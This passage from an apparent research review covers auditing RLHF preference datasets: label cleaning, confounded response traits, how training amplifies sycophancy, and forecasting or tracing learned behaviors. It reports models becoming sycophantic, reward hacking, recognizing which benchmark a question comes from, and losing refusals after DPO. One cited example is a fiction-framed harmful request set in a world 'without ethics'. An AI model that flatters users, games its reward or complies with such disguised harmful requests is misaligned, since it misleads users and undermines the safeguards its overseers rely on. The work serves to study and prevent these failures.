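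The filtered sets contain fewer pairs than the uncleaned pool, so their advantage can't come from having more data. Adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't raise the score above the starting model's.

In a separate test, human annotators raised the score by only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two responses, but by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. A trusted set that people label in a hurry may be little better than the data it is meant to check.

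An auditor can run a similar check on a small scale by mixing 200 flagged pairs with 200 approved ones, hiding the labels and flags, and having careful annotators pick the better response or declare a toss-up. The results show how often the flags are right and how many errors the checker misses, each to within about seven percentage points. Checking the approved pairs is worth the expense because they may contain most of the errors. In the Shapley audit, about nine in ten of the estimated errors were outside the flagged group.

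### Better scores or less reward hacking?

Most of this evidence concerns how well a model predicts labels. When the Shapley researchers repaired the HH-RLHF training data, test accuracy rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, but a second run with the same repairs reached only 68.55%. They did not examine the trained model's responses. Liu and colleagues point out that even large gains on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other benchmarks or to trained policies.

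A few studies did test policies. Wang and colleagues flipped suspicious labels, trained a reward model, and used it for reinforcement learning. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4-turbo preferred the new policy's responses 66 times and the ordinary policy's 10 times. On helpfulness prompts, each policy won 20 times. The new policy also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, but some of that may be due to its longer answers, which averaged 364 tokens instead of 338.

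Liu and colleagues' reward model also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 across four benchmarks when trained with it, and 34.4 when trained with the better of two older reward models. Language models grade these benchmarks, though, so a policy could score higher by exploiting biases that the graders share with the reward model.

The paper's best evidence on reward hacking comes from two other tests. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, an earlier reward model scored 49.3% and a new one of the same size scored 86.5%. The second test used best-of-N sampling on questions with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising with N for all of the new reward models, except for one model on one set of science questions. If the policy were hacking the reward, accuracy would eventually fall. But the older models differ from the new ones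 in more than label quality, so neither test isolates the effect of cleaning.

To isolate the effect of cleaning, researchers could train one reward model on the cleaned pairs and another on an equally large random sample of the original pairs. They would then optimize policies against each model with increasing pressure and have people who took no part in the cleaning judge the responses. None of these studies includes this comparison.

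## Which response traits the labels reward

Hurried annotators who always pick the longer response would pass consistency checks, but an auditor would see the pattern by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

The simplest comparison takes the pairs in which only one response has a given trait and counts how often annotators chose that response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork reward data, the training set of several public reward models. Annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time.

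Average lengths don't show how often the longer response was chosen. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A gap this small could occur even if the chosen response were 30 characters longer in nine pairs out of ten and 110 characters shorter in the tenth.

### Traits that occur together

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a list and one without, and annotators care only about length. They choose the longer response 70% of the time.

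| | Pairs | Share in which the list wins |
|---|---|---|
| The response with the list is longer | 800 | 70% |
| The response with the list is shorter | 200 | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 62% |

Lists win 62% of the time overall, although nobody was looking at them. This is confounding: one trait gets the credit for another that tends to accompany it. A regression that includes both traits can separate them. If $f_k(A)$ measures trait $k$ in response A, then

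$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = a + \sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big].$$

The constant $a$ captures any preference for the response shown first. In the example, the weight is 0.85 for being longer and zero for having a list. This regression is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of traits, so the weights are in the same units as a reward model's scores.

The regression can only correct for traits that the auditor measures. If the longer response is more accurate in 70% of pairs, annotators who judge only accuracy will choose it 70% of the time. Without a measure of accuracy, the regression would again give length a weight of 0.85. An auditor can also control for too much. If annotators want detail, which makes responses longer, holding length constant hides part of that preference.

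Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid some of these problems by building pairs that differ mainly in one trait. For example, a language model rewrites a response to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out most side effects of the rewriting. For each of five traits, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the response scored higher by each of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

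The reward models and people mostly agreed about lists, but for jargon and vagueness they made opposite choices on more than half of the pairs. So a trait with a small advantage in the labels, such as jargon at 54.4%, can become a much larger problem in the reward model. The jargon in the rewritten responses was extreme, though ("hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure), and the people who judged it weren't the ones who labeled the training data.

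### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because someone has to decide what the user believes and whether the response agrees. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A regression on these traits predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

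Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being chosen. No single trait changed that probability by more than about six points, but training can amplify an effect of this size. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of 0.24, and policy training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of such a response by about 11.

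Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also judged whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, and to Community Alignment, a set of four-way comparisons by annotators in five countries. The lower rows show how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

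| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that annotators simply like flattery. This fits Community Alignment well but doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid facts. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about ±13 points, so I wouldn't rely much on the result for any single category.

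The many ties also shrink the overall gaps. Among pairs that differ, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Even if labelers favor agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. When most users in the dataset are right, that simpler rule fits the labels nearly as well. Using language models as labelers adds a further risk of rewarding sycophancy. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, three commercial models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

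### Traits nobody thought to list

A regression on 23 chosen traits can't reveal a 24th. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the auditor subtracts response B's numbers from response A's.
2. A sparse autoencoder breaks this difference down into a few features. It is a small network that compresses its input into a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from the list. With so few numbers available for each pair, each tends to capture one recurring pattern. Here there are 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means that A shows the feature more, and a negative value that B does.
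3. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the responses differ. A second model, given only the description, marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The auditor keeps the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. A regression predicts the label from each feature $z$ and the difference in word count $\ell$:

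$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a + w z + c\,\ell).$$

The first three steps don't use the labels, so an auditor can run them before paying for annotation. They show which traits differ within pairs, and labels can only reveal preferences about those traits. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options.

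The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the traits it found:

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes actionable steps | +17 |
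| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The labels favored direct answers and structured formatting in many datasets, but most preferences held only in some datasets. For example, jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who combines these datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels, even if each dataset is internally consistent.

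The sustainability result shows why an auditor should read the response pairs as well as the statistics. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. In one pair, the user wants ideas for formal outfits, and the rejected response recommends renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. The annotators seem to have rejected it because it included an irrelevant lecture. A reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

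Each regression controls only for length, so other traits can still be confounded. A refusal rarely has headings, for instance, so some of the advantage of formatting on LMArena may be a penalty for refusing. When the researchers put the ten strongest features into a single regression for each of five datasets, 47 of the 50 remained significant. They don't claim that the features caused the choices, and they correctly point out that a model can learn a feature either way. But the cause matters once a policy starts to produce the trait without whatever used to accompany it.

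The features also miss a lot in some datasets. They achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues' 23 traits nearly matched a reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, probably because GPT-4 could read the prompt and judge qualities such as truthfulness, which a difference between two embeddings captures badly. An auditor with the budget should use both methods.

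### Votes against refusals

The strongest preference in the LMArena data was against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of this feature and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2%, while other scores stayed within the margin of error. The paper's "+37%" safety gain refers to this rise of 37 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy. The researchers didn't measure the effect on a policy. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model was reliably choosing unsafe answers. The new model was still wrong more than half the time.

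Flipping labels worked badly in Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods, where committees of models decided which labels were wrong. It worked here because the researchers knew which trait they wanted to change and in which direction. But the voters seem to have wanted the answers they voted for, so their votes probably weren't errors, and the relabeling replaced their preference with the developer's. Before using the repaired reward model, a developer should check that it hasn't also started to favor refusals of harmless requests.

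### Intended traits and side effects

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, make the developer's intentions explicit. They divide traits into target features, which the dataset is supposed to teach, and spoiler features, which a model may pick up by accident. For HH-RLHF, the targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 marked which traits each response had. The researchers then regressed the scores of a reward model, rather than the labels, on these marks:

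$$r(x,y) = a_x + \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x,y) + \text{error}.$$

The constant $a_x$ allows for differences between prompts. They ran the regression on two versions of a small public reward model, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. With HH-RLHF added, the weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Someone auditing only the finished model would have found that it rewarded eloquence and might have attributed this to HH-RLHF, although most of the effect was probably present without it.

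The paper's "alignment resistance" of 26% is the share of pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response higher. This is one minus the model's accuracy, and 74% accuracy is ordinary for HH-RLHF. In a test of spoilers, another model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and accuracy fell by three points. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected response rose by 13%.

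Unlike Movva and colleagues' method, SEAL requires a trained reward model and a list of traits. But it measures what that model learned, and the auditor can use its division of traits into targets and spoilers to decide which weights are a problem.

### When optimization increases a trait

How much a trait spreads during policy training depends on its reward and on how often the starting model already produces it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the relationship from the closed form for the best policy. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, $p$ the share of the starting model's responses that have it, and Δ the difference in mean reward between responses with and without it. For a single prompt,

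$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to get higher rewards. The equality on the left is exact, and the approximation holds when optimization is weak, meaning that β is large.

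Suppose 20% of responses have a trait, its mean reward advantage is 0.5, and β = 1. The approximation gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 percentage points. If the reward depends only on the trait, the exact rise is 9.2 points, because the odds grow from 0.25 to 0.25 × $e^{0.5}$ = 0.41, a share of 29.2%. With β = 0.1, the share would reach 97%. If only 1% of responses had the trait initially, the rise at β = 1 would be about half a point. An auditor should therefore sample from the starting model as well as examine the labels.

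### Win rates and log-odds

The mean reward gap comes from the labels, but a simple win rate may not reveal its direction. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the average log-odds over pairs where one response has the trait and the other lacks it:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is a response with the trait and $y_0$ is a response without it, both drawn from the starting model. If the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_0$.

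For example, ten such pairs could include nine in which 60% of people prefer the response with the trait and one in which only 1% do. The average win rate is then 54%, which looks like a mild preference for the trait. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which is enough to outweigh the other nine and bring $B$ to (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09.

This correction is safe only when optimization is very weak. Suppose that responses without the trait all score zero, and those with it score 0.41 nine times out of ten and −4.60 otherwise. At first, the policy produces slightly less of the trait, as the negative statistic predicts. As optimization strengthens, the low-scoring tenth nearly disappears while the other responses with the trait keep becoming more common. Once β falls below about 10, the trait is more common than it was at the start, and at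 β = 1 it has risen from 20% to 25%. Best-of-2 sampling would raise it to 33%, because it uses only the ranking of the two responses. The naive win rate predicts this increase correctly, while the statistic wrongly predicts a decrease. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very high rewards can reverse the direction under strong optimization, and this example shows that rare, very low rewards can too.

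The theorem can also fail when preferences don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, such as when they are cyclic. The researchers construct a case with four responses where $B$ is 0.32 but the learned reward gap is −0.07. They prove that the gap is still positive if $B$ exceeds $e/[\delta(1-\delta)]$, where $e$ is the model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, this guarantee requires $B$ to be above 0.22. These results assume unlimited data.

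A single label isn't enough to estimate a pair's log-odds, so the auditor usually has to take them from a fitted model. The sign of $B$ can then depend on details that the model is unlikely to get right. If the lopsided pair in the example were at 5% instead of 1%, $B$ would be positive. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would also make it positive, even though no pair's majority would change. An auditor should report the win rate alongside $B$ and treat a conflict between them as a reason to sample from an optimized policy.

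### A test with reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the responses.

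On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean reward. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that a reward gap measured on one model's responses can predict another model's behavior. But the researchers measured trained reward models and never computed the mixed-pair statistic on the models' training data, so the result is not evidence about labels. Some success was also expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or confident style.

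Even if the labels reward sycophancy, training on them may not increase every form of it. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the model also rewarded traits that compete with sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels favor agreement more when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. The existing datasets don't test this cleanly. Annotators wrote the prompts in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, yet the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. A direct test would have a second group label the same pairs.

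### Correcting one trait at a time

An auditor who finds an unwanted trait can add pairs in which the response with the trait loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five traits. The share of pairs on which the reward models conflicted with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' RewardBench scores changed little.

Correcting for one trait can also push a policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses but made them more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change in either case, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have concluded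 that the correction had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit data can always distinguish a real fix from a shift to another bias, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in that data. The difference appears only in what an optimized policy writes, so they recommend optimizing at least two starting models against the corrected reward, by best-of-N or by training, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. Their experiment changed the reward directly, so whether relabeling a dataset causes similar shifts remains untested, but best-of-N sampling could check this with little compute.

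## Forecasting behavior from the data

A developer who knows which traits the labels reward still can't tell how much a particular model will change. A model that already uses headings in every answer can't learn to use them more often, and 50 pairs on an unusual subject may change nothing. Several research teams therefore run the dataset through the model before training and use the model's internal activity to forecast what it will learn.

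Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire have the most developed method for preference pairs. They tested it mainly on Dolci, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate single example responses) but not yet DPO.

### From activations to a forecast

Like *What's In My Human Feedback?*, the method uses a sparse autoencoder to break responses down into features. The difference is that this autoencoder reads the internal activity of the model about to be trained, instead of the output of a separate embedding model. The procedure has six steps:

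1. For each of 259,842 pairs, measure how often each of about 65,000 features is active in the chosen response and in the rejected one. A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of the response's tokens.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This produced 814 groups, including one for scripture, doctrine and worship.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters according to which feature groups appear in either response. This step ignores which response won. Otherwise, the clusters would contain differences between chosen and rejected responses by construction.
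4. For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, calculate

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{\text{features present only in the chosen response} - \text{features present only in the rejected one}}{\text{features in the group}}.$$

5. Compare the average of $u$ inside each data cluster $k$ with its average in the rest of the dataset:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar u^{\text{in}}_{k,m} - \bar u^{\text{out}}_{k,m}.$$

6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only the results that have the same sign in both.

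Suppose a group has ten features, four of which appear only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response. Then $u$ is 0.3 for that pair. If $u$ averages 0.12 inside a cluster and 0.05 outside it, Δ is 0.07. Longer responses contain more features, so if annotators chose longer responses throughout the dataset, nearly every feature group would look preferred without subtracting the outside average.

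The split-half check is weak by itself because a combination of cluster and feature group with no real effect would still pass half the time, and there are about 417,000 combinations. The researchers also rank the results by the smaller of the two halves' effects, which gives better protection because a fluke is unlikely to be large in both halves.

A second version of the method first groups features that occur in the same prompts. For each group, it selects the pairs whose prompts show the group most strongly and looks for response features that the labels favor in those pairs. An auditor can then distinguish labels that reward refusing dangerous requests from labels that reward refusing harmless ones, which an average over the whole dataset would combine.

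### What the forecasts found in Dolci

The method pointed to several behaviors that Dolci's creators presumably didn't want. The researchers confirmed that DPO increased them, then tried to prevent this. They also planted a habit of mentioning goblins, as a test with a known answer.

| Behavior after DPO | Effect of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Complies with more harmful requests | fairly consistent improvement across four models |
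| Invents links when asked about sensitive topics | partial reduction |
| Flatters users who propose dubious physics theories | no statistically reliable reduction |
| Writes strange fan fiction that it used to refuse | no statistically reliable reduction |
| Recognizes which benchmark a question comes from | no statistically reliable reduction |
| Mentions goblins (planted) | large reduction |

The loss of safeguards came partly from pairs in which a harmful request is presented as fiction. Goodfire's announcement of the method, *Predictive Data Debugging*, quotes a prompt set in "Cyberia", a world without ethics, where the model has to find someone who sells a certain substance. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a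 general decline in refusals.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same decline in the public versions of Olmo 3 7B, a model trained on Dolci. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the ordinary and the reasoning version. On 1,200 prompts from one safety test, the ordinary version gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in its final form, after DPO and reinforcement learning. On a second test with 440 prompts, the rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.9%, or about four more unsafe answers. These results confirm the change in behavior but don't test the forecast.

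Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created Dolci and Olmo, points out that researchers already knew to test for compliance with harmful requests. The fan fiction better shows what the method can add, because few people would think to write a test for it. In one cluster of pairs, the chosen responses describe characters passing gas in a pond until the fish die, while the rejected responses politely decline.

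The most reliable repair for the safeguards was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted trait from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In DPO, the correction enters the loss of each pair. If the trait already explains why the chosen response won, the policy learns little from that pair. For example, if the chosen response leads by 3 points on the weighted trait score, the initial slope of the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05. A larger λ can push the policy beyond what it would learn from the data, whereas removing pairs can only keep it from learning something. Goodfire describes the result as training on a "debugged dataset", but in the paper, changing the loss worked more consistently than changing the data.

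Behaviors tied to particular prompts were harder to repair. Sycophancy barely changed overall during DPO, and the increase appeared mainly in replies to pseudo-profound physics questions. When the researchers removed the fan fiction pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of similar examples, so an auditor who examines only the preference pairs may miss part of the cause.

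The goblin test is less convincing than Goodfire suggests. The researchers planted the trait in about 5% of the data, as they did with overconfidence, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Four interventions reduced this substantially. In the paper, the researchers built their goblin detector from examples written to show the trait, so the test shows that they can remove a trait they already know about, though Goodfire presents it as proof that the method can find and fix a known problem. The planted pairs were also about 50 times as numerous as the pairs in a cluster that makes up 0.1% of Dolci.

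### How much an R² of 0.9 proves

The evidence that the forecasts work in general is the match reported earlier, an R² of 0.9 for response features across the dataset and 0.58 for features tied to particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues expected the second figure to be lower because the prompt clusters often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

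The higher figure is easy to overinterpret because the same features were used to make the forecast and to measure the outcome. For example, a feature that seems to represent refusals might actually respond to apologies. If the chosen responses contain fewer apologies, the trained model will probably apologize less, and the forecast of fewer refusals will look correct even if the model refuses as often as before.

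Large changes in behavior have the most influence on R². DPO often changes length and formatting a great deal, so a method that forecasts these well could reach an R² of 0.9 while forecasting rare behaviors badly. The paper doesn't compare the method with a simpler forecast based on length and formatting. Goodfire argues that the method should beat a language model that reads the dataset, because that model would have to predict what another model will learn, but the paper doesn't test this either.

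Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to developers, so an independent test would be valuable. Someone outside the company would write down forecasts before training, including forecasts of no change, for datasets and models that weren't used to develop the method. The test prompts should come from outside the dataset, and people or simple text searches should measure the behavior. The tester should report every forecast so that readers can see how many false alarms accompanied the successes.

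Dolci and the Olmo checkpoints are public, so other researchers could run such a test now, though its results would apply only to the training recipe they used. They would also have to resolve an inconsistency in the paper, which places the autoencoder at layer 24 in one passage and layer 20 in another.

### Forecasting changes in values

A simpler method has had mixed results. Researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tried to forecast changes in the values that models express, such as respect for intellectual property or sexual freedom. They used 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two of 265 values. They used a language model to judge which value each answer favored, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judgments to score each value.

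To forecast the effects of DPO, the team subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen response, then averaged the differences over the dataset. They also calculated a direction in the model's activations for each value, using sample responses that express it. They predicted that the values whose directions best matched the average difference would rise most, and compared this predicted ranking with the actual changes in Olmo and several other models.

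Forecasts from activations beat chance more consistently than the alternatives, but the team calls its overall results somewhat inconclusive. Text embeddings from a separate model worked better for supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data. They failed on a dataset of buggy code, for which activations gave a moderately accurate forecast. The code looks harmless as text, but training on it still weakened some safety-related values.

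Much of the success may come from predicting how often the model refuses. Some values, such as respect for intellectual property, often lead a model to refuse, so they tend to rise and fall together. Someone who knew only whether refusals would become more or less common could often have predicted much of the ranking.

The team got similar forecasts from 1% of the data. Sampling reduces the compute needed, but the similar forecasts also suggest that the method measures a dataset's average tendency. One percent of Dolci is about 2,600 pairs, which would include only two or three from a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the dataset.

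Training on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, even though the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. The team attributes this to the chosen responses being much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. An auditor can't detect this problem by comparing chosen and rejected responses, so they should also sample the starting model's own answers to the same prompts.

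The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model already does. When the team flipped the labels in a 16,000-pair version of Olmo's DPO dataset, the model's values changed more than they did with the original labels, mostly toward refusing. A forecast based only on the difference between the two responses in each pair would predict equal and opposite changes.

### Forecasts for supervised fine-tuning

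Two other projects forecast the effects of supervised fine-tuning, where the data contains no rejected responses. Their scores therefore don't show how well the same methods would work on preference pairs.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied datasets with hidden biases. None of the examples seemed related to pandas, for instance, but a model trained on them named the panda as its favorite animal more often. To forecast such changes, the researchers averaged the untrained model's internal state at the end of each training example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions:

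$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h.$$

Here $a$ is the model's normal activation at a given layer, $\bar h$ is the dataset's average at that layer, and α controls the strength. If the model then names pandas more often, the forecast is that training will have the same effect. For Qwen3-14B, the method needed 18% of the computing time of actual training on the panda data and 27% on the New York data. The table shows how often the model named each target as its favorite:

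| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts have the right direction for three of the four targets, but the forecast for Reagan is far too low. Training on data without the hidden bias also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself caused that drop.

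The choice of α is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", which in their safety tests meant the value that raised the rate of unsafe answers most. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so anyone who always picks the largest increase will almost never forecast a decrease.

Some of the predicted increases may not come from the data's content either. For one set of harmless instructions that included safety topics, adding the average raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 47.3%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 48.0%. If the average represented what the data teaches, the two should have opposite effects. Actual training raised the rate only to 41.9%.

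*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger test, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase one failure mode significantly and by more than harmless training would. The answers come from real training runs, in which the researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training.

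The forecaster doesn't need access to the model's internal activity. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report on any harmful patterns. A second step scores how coherently the data pushes toward each failure mode, and the highest score serves as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts. To forecast a given failure mode, a logistic regression combines its score, the highest score, how often it appeared in other training runs, and how often the untrained model already shows it.

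The regression was fitted on weaker models and tested on the five most capable ones, with datasets not used in the fitting. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, while leading language models that forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a balanced test set, where guessing would be right half the time.

The regression's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134 (lower is better). The failure mode increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four inputs without the regression and ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's. A developer therefore shouldn't trust a language model's stated probabilities without checking them.

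Many of these datasets contain flaws that the researchers planted, which are probably easier to spot than the accidental patterns in a real preference dataset. The multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for behavior. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset, the trained models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, their advantage over models trained on the unfiltered data was within the margin of error.

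### Tracing a known behavior to its data

Forecasting behavior from the data is harder than tracing, which means finding the preference pairs responsible for a behavior that training has already produced. Tracing is easier because the auditor knows what to look for and that it happened.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a problem in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor before DPO, but afterward it complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

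The researchers collected 150 prompts of this kind on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterward. They ran both responses through the earlier version of the model, subtracted its average activations on the refusal from those on the compliant answer, and averaged the results into a single behavior vector. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they calculated the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses. They suspected the pairs whose differences aligned most closely with the behavior vector.

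They tested these suspicions by changing the data and repeating DPO, then measured harmful answers to 120 new prompts:

| Change to the dataset | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspicious pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't hurt performance on tests of math, instruction following or excessive refusals, while swapping the labels slightly lowered the math score. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 once the behavior vector existed. Using GPT-5-mini to rank the pairs cost about $500, and removing the pairs it ranked highest reduced the behavior less.

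Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of these pairs were mislabeled. For some pairs, whether the label is wrong depends on the developer's policy. In one highly ranked pair, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen response provides it. A developer might reasonably want a model that writes such a poem but refuses to spread false information about a competitor.

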